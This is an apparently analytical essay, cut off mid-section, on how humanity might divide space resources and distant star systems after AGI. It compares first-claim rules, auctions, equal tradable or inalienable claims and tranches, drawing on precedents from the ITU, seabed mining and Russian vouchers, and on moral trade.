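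The UN working group on space resources aims to reach consensus on a set of principles in 2027, after up to six more meetings, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The General Assembly could then adopt the principles as a resolution. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* lists rules on benefit sharing only as possible later work, so the principles may not settle who gets what even if they are adopted.

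### Why first-claim rules are cheap and wasteful

Until countries agree on something else, national laws and the accords together come close to a first-claim rule. The economist Dean Lueck, in a 1995 article on first possession, explains that such rules are common because they are cheap to run. Officials only have to establish who came first, and need not value the resource, compare applicants or hold a sale.

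The cost falls on the claimants, who have a reason to move too early. Suppose claiming an asteroid costs $10 billion, investors can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, and the asteroid's yearly income grows by 3 percent a year. An owner with no rivals would wait until the income reached $500 million, because until then, putting off the expense saves more in interest than the asteroid would earn. Rivals can't afford to wait. One of them will move as soon as the asteroid is worth what it costs to claim:

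income / (0.05 − 0.03) = $10 billion, so income = $200 million

That happens about 31 years too early, and the winner makes no profit. The race destroys the entire value of the right to wait, which would have been worth about $3.3 billion at that date.

Terry Anderson and Peter Hill made this criticism of American homesteading in a 1990 article, *The Race for Property Rights*. Because settlers had to farm the land to earn it, many moved west before farming there was profitable. The land cost them almost no money, but claiming it early meant years of hardship and poor harvests.

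Lueck's analysis also shows that a first-claim rule wastes least when one claimant is far ahead of its rivals. If one company could claim the asteroid for $5 billion while its rivals still needed $10 billion, it would only have to move just before they did. It would gain nearly $5 billion, compared with about $5.2 billion if it had no rivals. A claimant that far ahead is also likely to get nearly everything.

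It also matters whether the first claimant gets the whole deposit or only what it has removed. Early American oil law took the second approach. Neighbours drilled into the same reservoir and pumped as fast as they could, because others might pump out any oil they left. The American space law has the same weakness, since it gives a company the ice it extracts but not the deposit. Safety zones might reduce the problem by keeping rivals at a distance, but they would also make extraction rights more like ownership of land.

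### Orbits and radio frequencies

Governments have used a first-come, first-served rule in space for decades. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a register of the radio frequencies and orbits that satellites use. A government files on behalf of an operator, and in most frequency bands the earlier filing has priority. Later applicants must show that they won't interfere with earlier ones.

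Filing for an orbital position costs little compared with building a satellite, so countries have claimed far more positions than they could use. Around 1990, Tonga filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. It had no satellites and planned to rent the positions out. After satellite operators protested, Tonga kept only some of the positions.

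The claims are now much larger. Rwanda filed in 2021 for about 327,000 satellites, and Chinese organisations filed for about 200,000 in December 2025. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as orbital data centres.

To discourage empty claims, the ITU gives an operator seven years to bring its frequencies into use. Since 2019, operators of large constellations in low orbit have also had to deploy a tenth of their satellites within two years after that deadline, half within five years and all within seven. The ITU scales back the claims of operators that fall behind. On that timetable, an operator claiming a million satellites would have to deploy an average of almost 200 a day for 14 years.

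But the register covers only radio. SpaceX's data centres would communicate mainly by laser, which the ITU doesn't regulate, and no international body allocates physical space in low orbit. A million satellites could crowd out other users there even if they used little radio spectrum.

The ITU does not rely entirely on first claims. Since 1988 it has reserved a geostationary position and some frequencies for every member, because poorer countries feared that nothing would be left by the time they could afford satellites. The Secure World Foundation suggests that the ITU's principles of equitable and efficient use could be a model for the Moon. Ten countries have already filed for frequencies on or around the Moon, according to Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026).

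The ITU can't punish a country that ignores the register. Countries mostly comply because two satellites that use the same frequency in the same place can ruin each other's signals, so even the largest operator needs others to stay off its frequencies.

### The deep seabed

The deep seabed is the best test of an allocation rule written before the resource could be used. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals under the high seas the common heritage of mankind, long before anyone could mine them commercially. Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, it explicitly bars companies as well as countries from appropriating them. Anyone who wants to mine them needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority.

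The convention also requires a company or wealthy country that applies for a contract to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The authority can then set one half aside for developing countries. Since the applicant doesn't know which half it will get, it has little reason to divide the area unfairly.

The United States never ratified the convention, even after other countries rewrote its mining terms in 1994 partly to win American support. In April 2025, President Trump ordered his agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) changed its rules in January 2026 to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time, under a 1980 American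 law meant to be temporary. The next day, The Metals Company applied through its US subsidiary for rights to 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. In May, NOAA found that the application fully complied with the law's requirements, and the company expects a final decision by early 2027.

Part of that area overlaps with sites where sister companies based in Nauru and Tonga already hold exploration contracts from the seabed authority. Those sites came from the half reserved for developing countries. In July 2025 the authority's council asked for an investigation into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. The authority has been working on rules for commercial mining for over a decade but has not finished them.

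The agreed rule held while mining was unprofitable, but it is now under serious threat because the United States, the most powerful country, never joined the convention and wants the minerals. The rule still has some force. Legal 500 notes that companies mining under American permits could face legal action under other countries' laws, and miners need ships, refineries and customers, many of them in countries that belong to the convention. The need for customers on Earth would not restrain someone who settled another star system.

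### A clause about other stars

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes that any new space law or treaty include a short clause about other stars. The clause could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or for claims to resources there, or it could allow such journeys only after someone had verified that their purpose was scientific. He thinks advocates might get it adopted without much resistance, because officials regard rapid settlement as extremely unlikely in the next few decades.

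The Outer Space Treaty is some evidence that early wording can matter. Governments agreed to its ban on national claims before anyone had reached the Moon, and when American astronauts planted a flag there two years later, the United States claimed no territory. Its 2015 law also expressly disclaims sovereignty over celestial bodies. The ban has thus influenced how governments and companies pursue resources, though it hasn't stopped them from claiming what they extract.

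The history of the Moon Agreement suggests that a new clause on other stars would not pass easily. In 1980 the L5 Society, a small group of space-colony enthusiasts, campaigned successfully against American ratification, although lunar mining was then decades away. The agreement covers only the solar system. Since Article II of the Outer Space Treaty already forbids national claims to other stars, a new clause would be most useful if it also covered companies and restricted launches.

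The clause could go in the UN principles, but these will not be binding, and because the group works by consensus, one government could block it. At the April 2026 session, one delegation said that no further binding agreements were needed, according to a United Nations transcript. A clause in national launch laws would have more immediate force. Article VI already requires governments to authorise private missions, so a government could refuse a licence to any probe leaving the solar system. It would have to do so before launch, because a probe travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light would be hard to recall.

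MacAskill also suggests "if... then" agreements, which would take effect only if a specified event occurred, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments that consider rapid settlement unrealistic could sign without changing their minds. The trigger would need careful drafting, because a fast-growing space economy could pass 1 percent and become dominant before officials compiled the figures.

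### What would make a powerful state comply?

The Outer Space Treaty's terms allow any member to withdraw on one year's notice, and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. The United States may not need to withdraw, since it already interprets the treaty as permitting large-scale extraction.

Countries have the best reason to agree while nobody knows who will be ahead. Suppose a country thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning all the stars in a race. It might well accept a guaranteed 60 percent of them instead, and avoid spending resources on a race. If its chance later rises to 99 percent, it would give up an expected 39 percent of the stars by keeping the agreement, so the country most able to break the agreement would also have the most to gain from breaking it.

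The ITU avoids this problem because even its strongest members need their rivals' cooperation every day. A treaty on claims to other star systems would lack that advantage if owners could defend their systems alone. Compliance would then have to depend either on whatever power other countries still had at the time of launch, such as control over chipmaking equipment, or on AI systems that enforced the treaty.

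A clear clause could still make that power easier to use. If every government had agreed that an unapproved launch beyond the solar system was a breach, rivals could respond without first arguing over whether it was one. A year's notice of withdrawal would give them time to act, if the country leaving honoured it and had not already prepared in secret. The clause would probably help most if several countries were nearly able to launch and each would wait if it expected the others to. It would do little against one country so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

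## What allocation rules have been proposed, and how would each work out?

Even a treaty that every government obeyed would need a rule for allocating the stars. Who got them would depend partly on who already owned the machines on Earth, since those owners could outbid everyone else or build the fastest probes. Proposals for sharing wealth after AGI are therefore relevant to space too, although most of them are about incomes.

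### Who would control the machines?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts these proposals by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces the income. It leaves aside how the state raises the money.

| Scheme | What citizens receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Yearly gifts from the owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Private owners, subject to tax and regulation |
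| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services paid for by capital the state owns | Officials who vote the state's shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling | Citizens, as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment that its owner can direct, shut down or destroy | Citizens, directly |

If a company moves its robots abroad, a government that paid for a basic income by taxing the company loses the revenue. A government that owns a tenth of the shares still gets a tenth of the dividends, and so do citizens who own those shares themselves. But a state fund that votes the shares as a block may have more influence over the company than ten million people with a few shares each.

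The argument for giving people control instead of cash is that payments depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs its citizens' work. Workers can strike, and kill switches would similarly let people withhold machines. Trammell and Ho admit that such switches could be extremely dangerous. If ten million people could each disable some vital equipment, and one in a million did so recklessly in a given year, there would be ten incidents that year.

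They also think the worry about cash may be too fatalistic, because every rich country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because most workers expect to draw a pension themselves one day, while someone who owns a thousand robots has little reason to expect to need a basic income.

A government could also hand out cash and let people buy shares if they wanted control. Trammell and Ho give several reasons it might not want to. People may save too little, large funds may invest more cheaply, and selling shares can concentrate ownership, which can harm people who had no part in the sale. When one citizen sells her shares to a billionaire, her neighbours are hardly affected, but if all of them sell, the billionaire may be able to dictate to the government. Each seller has reason to ignore that effect,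 and the same problem arises with claims on stars.

### Taxes on capital, inheritance and land

Trammell and Patel want a high tax on capital, with a rate that rises with the owner's wealth. Owners would still control whatever the tax left them. If the government paid out the proceeds as cash, very few people could still end up owning the capital, so Trammell and Patel argue for redistributing capital itself.

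A flat consumption tax, returned to everyone in equal payments, would harm growth less because it doesn't penalise saving, but the most patient savers would still eventually own everything.

Capital flight is the main practical difficulty. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and one of them raises its tax. She can't easily move a factory, but she can make all her new investments in the other country. If she earns 5 percent a year and reinvests it, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If she earns 100 percent a year, it will take about seven months. Machines that wear out or become obsolete faster would shorten both times.

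Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital flight easier in other ways too. Factories that need no skilled workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space, where no country has jurisdiction. Today other countries can put pressure on a tax haven because its economy is usually small. If growth depended only on capital, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. A capital tax would therefore need an agreement among nearly all major economies, made before any could prosper by staying out.

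Taxes on large inheritances should do less to discourage saving. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They also suggest subsidising small inheritances, perhaps with a grant to every baby. But an inheritance tax raises nothing from owners who never die, and it would need special rules for perpetual trusts.

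Another proposed rule would require the rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. If an owner earned 30 percent a year in an economy growing by 20 percent, she would have to spend about 10 percent of her wealth a year to keep her share of total wealth from rising. The state would confiscate any of that amount she didn't spend, so the rule would work like a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit. She would keep control of her capital but could not use it to increase her share.

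Land is easier to tax than machines because owners can't move it abroad or produce less of it. But a tax can't take more than the land earns, or nobody will want to own it. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income, so a tax that took all of that and shared it equally would give each person 5 percent of the average income. In an economy a hundred times as rich as today's, that would be five times today's average income. A resource tax could therefore prevent poverty while doing little to reduce inequality. It could raise a larger share of world income if land and energy became the main constraints on growth, and a tax on the income from star systems might then raise a great deal.

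### Selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that AGI be developed by companies whose shares anyone can buy, a model he calls open global investment. In the version he describes for a single American company, "AGI Corp" sells shares to individuals around the world, sovereign wealth funds and other investors. If it goes public, it arranges the sale so that many people get shares.

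Under this model, the shareholders control the capital, subject to the law of the country where the company is based. But their control need not be proportional to their ownership, because Bostrom allows classes of shares with different voting rights. If the founders hold 10 percent of all shares, and their shares carry ten votes each while everyone else's carry one, the founders have 53 percent of the votes.

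Bostrom's model spreads ownership only among people who can afford to buy shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. Governments could buy shares for their citizens through a fund, which would combine Bostrom's model with one of Trammell and Ho's schemes.

Early investors would also keep a large advantage. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* turned down an invitation to invest in the AI company Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he didn't want to encourage another company to build dangerous AI. When he wrote his comment, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Before dilution, a dollar invested at the earlier valuation bought a stake 170 times as large as a dollar would at the later one. He objects that Bostrom's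 model would make founders' and early investors' outsized share of the universe look legitimate.

Companies already sell shares, so the model needs less new law than a global tax but would do little to correct the allocation that exists when it begins.

### The *AI 2040* scheme for space

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the world then decides how to divide the stars. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the group moved the division of the stars to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because policymakers in Washington might find galaxy auctions too strange.

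A critic says the epilogue gives a wide range of people claims on space resources that they can sell, even for assets on Earth, and some people end up buying other people's galaxies. According to the epilogue, this could leave a permanent underclass, though one that would be rich by the standards of 2026. One commenter puts each person's claim at roughly a ten-billionth of everything within reach. By one estimate, the reachable universe contains as much ordinary matter as 20 billion Milky Ways, so each claim would equal about two Milky Ways.

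The epilogue and supplement also consider changes to this basic scheme:

- **A waiting period.** People could not sell their claims at once. The supplement itself describes this as somewhat paternalistic.
- **Release in tranches.** The world might distribute 10 percent of the resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on.
- **A share for altruists.** A tenth of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically.

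If 1 percent of people qualified for the altruists' tenth of the universe, and everyone divided the other nine tenths equally, each altruist would get about 12 times as much as a person who didn't qualify. People would then have a strong reason to look altruistic, whatever they did in private. With so much at stake, the judges would need protection from bribery and threats.

The scheme's critic objects most strongly to letting people sell. He argues that extra luxury soon stops making people much happier, but extra energy can prolong a life almost without limit, so a person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. He also expects that if wealth at the time AGI arrives determines who owns the galaxies, people will take reckless risks beforehand to get rich and will resist any safety measure that might delay their gains. The supplement describes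 a similar danger, that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will compete for position when they should be reducing risks.

### A hundred people and one rich buyer

In a hypothetical world, 100 people own 100 units of wealth in total. Ada owns 50, and the other 99 own about half a unit each. The share of space she ends up with depends on the allocation rule and on how much the others want space.

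| Rule | What people do | Ada's share |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | Everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth | 50% |
| Auction | 90 of the others don't bid, and the rest spend the same fraction | 92% |
| Equal tradable claims, worth 50 units in total | Everyone puts the same fraction of their wealth, including their claim, into space | 34% |
| Equal tradable claims | 90 of the others sell to Ada, and she can pay | 91% |
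| Equal inalienable claims | Nobody can sell | 1% |

The difference between the first and fourth rows comes from the assumption that 90 people don't want space, not from equal tradable claims concentrating ownership more than an auction does. If those 90 people don't want space, Ada gets over 90 percent of it under either rule. If everyone wants it equally, she gets less under equal claims than in an auction, because the claims make the other 99 people richer.

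The two rules differ more reliably in who gets the money. Under tradable claims, Ada pays the people who sell to her. In an auction, she pays the organisers, so the others benefit only if the organisers share the proceeds.

Ada may not be able to buy 90 claims. She can afford that many only if each costs 0.56 units or less, which makes all 100 claims together worth at most 56 percent of existing wealth. If the claims are worth as much as everything else, each costs one unit and she can buy only 50. She then has 51 percent of space and no other wealth. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts for this reason that buyers could get more than a small minority of people to sell.

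The doubt looks reasonable if claims sell at high prices. World wealth is about $500 trillion. If all claims on space were also worth $500 trillion, each of the world's 8 billion people would receive a share worth about $62,500. A trillionaire who spent everything could buy the claims of only 16 million people, or 0.2 percent. Ada better represents a whole class, since by common estimates the richest 1 percent of adults own a little under half of the world's wealth. But people might sell their claims to distant galaxies for very little. At $1,000 per person, all the claims would cost $8 trillion, or 1.6 percent of world wealth.

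The sellers in the example might be glad of the money, since selling a claim for half a unit roughly doubles a seller's wealth. Ada pays 45 of her 50 units for the 90 claims, so the purchase doesn't make her richer that day. The trade favors her later if space gains value faster than whatever the sellers bought. If claims rose a hundredfold and no other prices changed, Ada would own about 4,555 units and each seller about 1, while someone who had kept a claim would own about 50. Whether this is unfair depends on why people sold. Someone who understood the odds and preferred money now has a weaker complaint than someone who had to sell to pay the rent.

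### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried equal tradable claims on a national scale. From October 1992 it gave nearly every citizen, including children, a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. It issued about 148 million vouchers, each with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

Russians could exchange a voucher for shares, give it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Many needed cash, because prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992 and wiped out many families' savings. For most of the programme, vouchers sold for between about $5 and $20 each. At $20, all the vouchers together were worth about $3 billion. By the summer of 1994 the government had used them to help privatise more than 14,000 companies. Auction prices implied that all of Russian industry was worth about $12 billion, less than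 some individual American companies.

Ownership soon became concentrated. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated that by 2003, twenty-two large private owners and their partners controlled about 40 percent of the industries they studied.

Ownership in Russia became concentrated only partly because people sold their vouchers. Most companies chose a plan that let their own managers and workers buy 51 percent of the voting shares before the public auction. Citizens had received equal vouchers, but they could usually buy only a minority stake with them, and managers often gained control by buying their workers' shares. In 1995 the government also began auctioning stakes in some of its most valuable companies to a few bankers, in sales widely regarded as rigged. One bank paid about $300 million for most of the oil company Yukos. Within two years, the company's stock market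 value was several billion dollars.

Voucher privatisation therefore suggests that equal claims are likely to end up with a few owners when people are short of cash, don't know what the assets are worth and face better-informed buyers. All three conditions could easily apply to people who hold claims to galaxies. The dividend in *AI 2040* would help with the shortage of cash. According to Astral Codex Ten, it starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. People with that income wouldn't need to sell a galaxy to pay their bills, though they still might not know what it was worth.

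Cheap sales may also be reversed. Some people expect that if galaxies sold for a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, a later government would cancel the sale as unfair. From 2003 the Russian state prosecuted the main owner of Yukos and took over most of the company through tax claims. The government had other reasons, including the owner's political ambitions, but the way he had acquired the company left him with little public support.

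### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic of *AI 2040* proposes equal claims that people may not sell, pledge as collateral or lease for a thousand years. The law already has similar rules. Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits, and most countries ban the sale of organs.

A ban on selling star systems also has to cover long-term contracts for what they produce. Suppose an owner may sell the energy her star system produces but not the system itself. If she can sign a contract for all of its energy over the next thousand years, she has in effect sold it for that period. If she can sell only one year's output at a time, she keeps control, but a buyer who wants to build something lasting there can't be sure of next year's supply.

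Control can also shift without any sale. In the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, citizens could not legally sell their vouchers to one another, but they could entrust them to investment funds. The funds collected about 70 percent of all voucher points in the first round, and some fund managers then stripped assets from the companies they controlled. Owners of distant star systems would depend even more on agents, who would probably be AIs.

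A waiting period before owners can sell delays sales, but it doesn't prevent them if owners are still poor when it runs out or if officials can shorten it. For example, under an 1887 law, the US government divided many Native American reservations into individual plots and held them in trust for 25 years so that owners could not sell them. In 1906 Congress let officials lift the restriction early. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. More than half of the loss was land the government classed as surplus and opened to others, but owners also lost tens of millions of acres through sales and unpaid taxes after the restriction ended.

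Owners of plots that stayed in trust could leave them to their heirs but could not easily sell them, so the number of owners per plot kept growing. In a 1987 case, the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, where the owner with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. Administering the tract cost far more each year than the $1,080 it earned. Inalienable star systems could have the same problem over many generations unless heirs could combine their shares or the shares returned to a common pool when an owner died.

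Even when the ban works, it prevents trades that both sides want. In the example above, 90 people would rather have money than space, and Ada would like to buy their shares, but the rule prevents the sale. The critic replies that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, even if only to mine it and send the output home. Still, a resource could remain for a very long time with someone who had little use for it.

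### Dividing some of it later

Another way to limit the damage from a bad division is to divide only some of the resources at first. If the first round covers 10 percent of all resources and Ada buys 91 percent of that, she has about 9 percent of the total. But if nothing changes before the next round, she will buy 91 percent of that too. Delay helps only if something improves between rounds, such as people's knowledge of what they are selling or the distribution of wealth.

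The first round could also make later ones more unequal. Whoever holds the first 10 percent can use it to build more machines and use the income to bid more the next time. They may also be closest to the unclaimed systems and could take them by force. The world would therefore need to guard unclaimed resources, perhaps with the nightwatchmen that Forethought proposes for every probe.

A critic of *AI 2040* suggests allocating only the space within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell to a future contest or public decision. The first sphere contains roughly ten million stars, about 0.004 percent of those in the Milky Way. A probe travelling at almost the speed of light would need about 1,000 years to reach its edge, so each round could take place shortly before settlers needed the next shell. However, the space between galaxies is nearly empty, so after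 settlers left the Milky Way and its satellites, more than a thousand consecutive rounds would have almost nothing to divide before the settlers reached Andromeda.

A commenter on a copy of Forethought's essay proposed an even slower approach, in which people would receive ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, and then receive ten times as much again. An equal share of the Sun's output would be about 20 trillion times the energy an average person uses today, so reaching it would take about 13 such steps, all inside the solar system. People would get practice with the rules while they could still enforce and change them. Getting everyone to wait would be difficult, because a group that skipped the later steps could launch probes first.

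### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Concentration | Waste | Scramble beforehand | Newcomers | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | Very high if one group is far ahead | A race may use up much of the value | To launch first | Get what is left | Owners must agree or lose by force |
| Auction | Follows wealth and interest in space | Low | To get rich before the sale | Must buy from owners | Requires buying back or confiscation |
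| Equal tradable claims | Depends on who sells | Low | Over who counts as a person, and for cash to buy claims | Must buy or inherit | Same as for an auction |
| Equal inalienable claims | Low at first | Some owners make poor use of their share | Over who counts as a person | Get nothing unless there is a reserve | The ban on sales can be lifted later |
| Tranches | Set again in each round | The cost of guarding unclaimed systems | Repeated before each round | Can join later rounds | Easy for whatever remains |

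Equal claims have an advantage while groups are still competing over the allocation, because everyone can understand and propose them without first working out who would gain. Once negotiators adjust the shares for need, merit or past contributions, each group has a reason to argue for its own formula, or to race for AGI so that it can impose one.

An equal division of space could give claims to governments or directly to individuals. If governments receive them in proportion to population, China's government gets about 17 percent of space. If individuals receive them, Chinese citizens get the same total, but their leaders don't automatically control it. Some people worry that a deal between governments could give a dictator permanent power over an enormous region that nobody else could enter. Direct claims reduce that risk only if people can hold and use them without their government's permission.

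The hardest problem for any equal division is how to provide for newcomers. In 1971 the United States settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations owned by the Native people then alive. Children born afterwards received shares only if they inherited them or existing shareholders voted to issue more, which some corporations later did. If outer space were divided this way, nearly everyone who will ever live would, like those children, be born after the shares were handed out.

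A rule that gives every newcomer an equal share has the opposite weakness, because it rewards multiplying. Digital minds might be able to copy themselves easily. If one of 100 people makes 900 copies of herself before a tranche is divided equally, she and her copies receive 90 percent of it. *AI 2040*'s critic suggests counting copies as a single owner. That works at first, but after a few centuries of separate experience the copies may be as different as cousins, and each would have a fair claim to be treated as a person. Making parents and copiers provide for newcomers out of their own shares would remove the reward for multiplying, but it would also leave children of large families with less.

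Trammell and Patel describe a slower version of the same problem. If governments permanently limit income inequality, the groups with the highest birth rates will eventually own most of the wealth.

The rules differ most in how easily people can correct them. A government that starts with a ban on sales can lift it later, but one that allows sales from the start can restore equal ownership only by taking property from people who paid for it. Under the Alaska settlement, for example, shares were supposed to become saleable at the end of 1991. Many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land, and in early 1988 Congress extended the ban indefinitely, while letting each corporation's shareholders vote to end it.

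## Would a different division make the future better, or only change who owns it?

A division of the stars could last for millions of years without making the future any better. Who owns them changes the future only if different owners want different things, they or their successors keep wanting those things, and later bargains don't lead to the same uses anyway.

### Would owners want the same things?

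If everyone with power eventually found the correct moral view and acted on it, it would hardly matter who owned what, even if a dictator controlled everything. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that such agreement is unlikely. People today widely agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both pay for hospitals. Once they can design minds, the first might fill a galaxy with minds that feel uniform bliss and have almost no desires to satisfy, which the second would consider a waste of the galaxy.

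More reflection may not bring people's moral views together. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to two people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close after 10 metres but perhaps not after 100 miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's mistakes about facts and logic without changing their initial moral views or how they want to reflect. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may be too strange for most people to act on. If there are none, there is no particular reason to expect different people to reach the same view.

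Some of today's agreement also comes from outside pressure. In 1890, the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy. The church's president announced a revelation against it that year, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The owner of a star system that nobody could attack would feel little pressure of this kind. AI that kept following the founders' instructions could also stop later generations from changing course.

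Great wealth might make owners more generous, because selfish wants usually run out sooner than the wish to do good. But billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. An owner of galaxies could also have selfish wants that never run out, such as for more copies of himself or for bigger monuments than a rival's.

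The division of resources matters more on some moral views than on others. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a view easygoing if it regards a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best one, and fussy if it does not. On an easygoing view, almost any decent owner would use resources well enough. On a fussy view, most owners would waste nearly everything they held, so the value of the future would depend heavily on whether the few who wouldn't received a share.

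### Moral trade

Owners who disagree can still bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the exchange.

In space the gains could be far larger, because some values take far fewer resources to satisfy than others. A group that wanted a pleasant human civilisation might be content with the Milky Way. It could leave every other galaxy to a group that wanted as many happy lives as possible and would always consider twice the resources twice as good.

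Suppose two groups own 100 star systems between them. The Homebodies hold 90 but care mainly about the five nearest to Earth, which they value at 19 points each. They value the other 95 at 5 points altogether. The Expanders hold 10 systems, including two of the nearest five, and value each system they hold at 1 point. The Homebodies start with 61.6 points and the Expanders with 10.

The Expanders offer their two nearby systems for 80 distant ones. If the Homebodies accept, they will have all five of the systems they care about and seven others, worth 95.4 points, and the Expanders will have 88 systems, worth 88 points. Both groups would gain if the Expanders received anywhere from 3 to 87 distant systems, so how much the Expanders gain depends on how well they bargain.

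At a price of 80, the Expanders should prefer a guaranteed tenth of the systems to an 87 percent chance of all 100. The size of a minority's share may matter less than whether the minority gets one at all, and whether it includes something other people want. If the Homebodies had started with all five nearby systems, they would already have had 99.5 points, so swapping stars with the Expanders could have gained them almost nothing.

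Such bargains also need trust. Ord points out that each side must believe that the other is keeping the deal and wouldn't have done the same thing for nothing. Paul, for example, might have been about to give up meat anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts practically unbreakable, but nobody can tell from a contract what someone would have done without it. They imagine most of the bargaining happening before settlement, when the groups would exchange claims to stars instead of the stars themselves. Waiting could make agreement harder, because once people are rich, they may have satisfied their modest wants and care mostly about things they always want more of.

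### When both groups want everything

Now suppose the Homebodies come to value every system equally, as the Expanders do. The Homebodies have 90 points and the Expanders have 10. One group can gain a system only if the other loses one, so no exchange of systems can make both better off, and the first division determines nearly all of the outcome.

The groups could still gain by using some systems in a way that both partly value. Suppose one such use gives each group 60 percent of what it would get from having the system to itself. If each group converts ten of its systems, the Homebodies have 80 + 20 × 0.6 = 92 points and the Expanders have 12. At 50 percent or less, neither would gain. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) observes that even with an almost perfect shared use, two groups with equal holdings could only double what they had.

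The case for caring about the first division is strongest when several groups have wants that can never be fully satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rough guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with such wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of this kind, altruists would make up about 1 percent of those competing for the distant galaxies, though they might not agree with one another.

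### Threats

Bargaining can also make things worse. The original Homebodies care mainly about the nearest systems and not at all about suffering. If the Expanders count a system full of suffering minds as minus 10 points, the Homebodies could threaten to fill five of their distant systems with such minds unless the Expanders hand over both nearby systems for nothing.

| Outcome | Homebodies' points | Expanders' points |
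|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 61.6 | 10 |
| Voluntary trade | 95.4 | 88 |
| The Expanders give in to the threat | 99.6 | 8 |
| The Homebodies carry out the threat | 61.3 | −40 |

The Homebodies do better by threatening than by trading, so they have no reason to trade. The Expanders end up with less than they started with, even though nobody has suffered.

The threat works only if the Expanders believe it, but technology that made promises binding could make threats binding too. The Expanders could bind themselves never to give in, and the Homebodies would then have no reason to threaten them if they learned of this before committing to the threat. If both sides had already bound themselves, the Homebodies would carry out the threat.

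Even rare threats could do enormous damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which people use 1 percent of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can. If good and bad things count equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value. If bad things count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing.

A ban on threats would be hard to write. Current law forbids threatening to commit a crime, but it allows people to threaten many lawful acts. To tell a threat from an ordinary offer, a court might have to know what the Homebodies would have done with their distant systems if the Expanders had never existed. In a mild example from Ord, someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A rule that banned the creation of suffering minds everywhere would avoid the question of motive, but somebody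 would have to enforce it inside every owner's territory.

### One owner or many?

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* defends having a single owner. It argues that most people are good when being good is easy, and that absolute, secure power and a loyal superintelligence would make being good very easy. It puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1 to 10 percent. But people who seize absolute power are probably worse than average. They might also hear few honest objections, since everyone around them would depend on their favour.

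Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to ask how many powerholders would be best. Most people in the model don't care about distant galaxies. A fraction p of people would fill them with flourishing lives, which the essay takes to be the right use, and a fraction q want them for something incompatible. These two kinds of people buy the distant galaxies cheaply at an auction and divide them. With N owners chosen at random, the expected share of the possible value is:

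[p / (p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The essay also considers "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. The table assumes that p and q are both 1 in 10,000.

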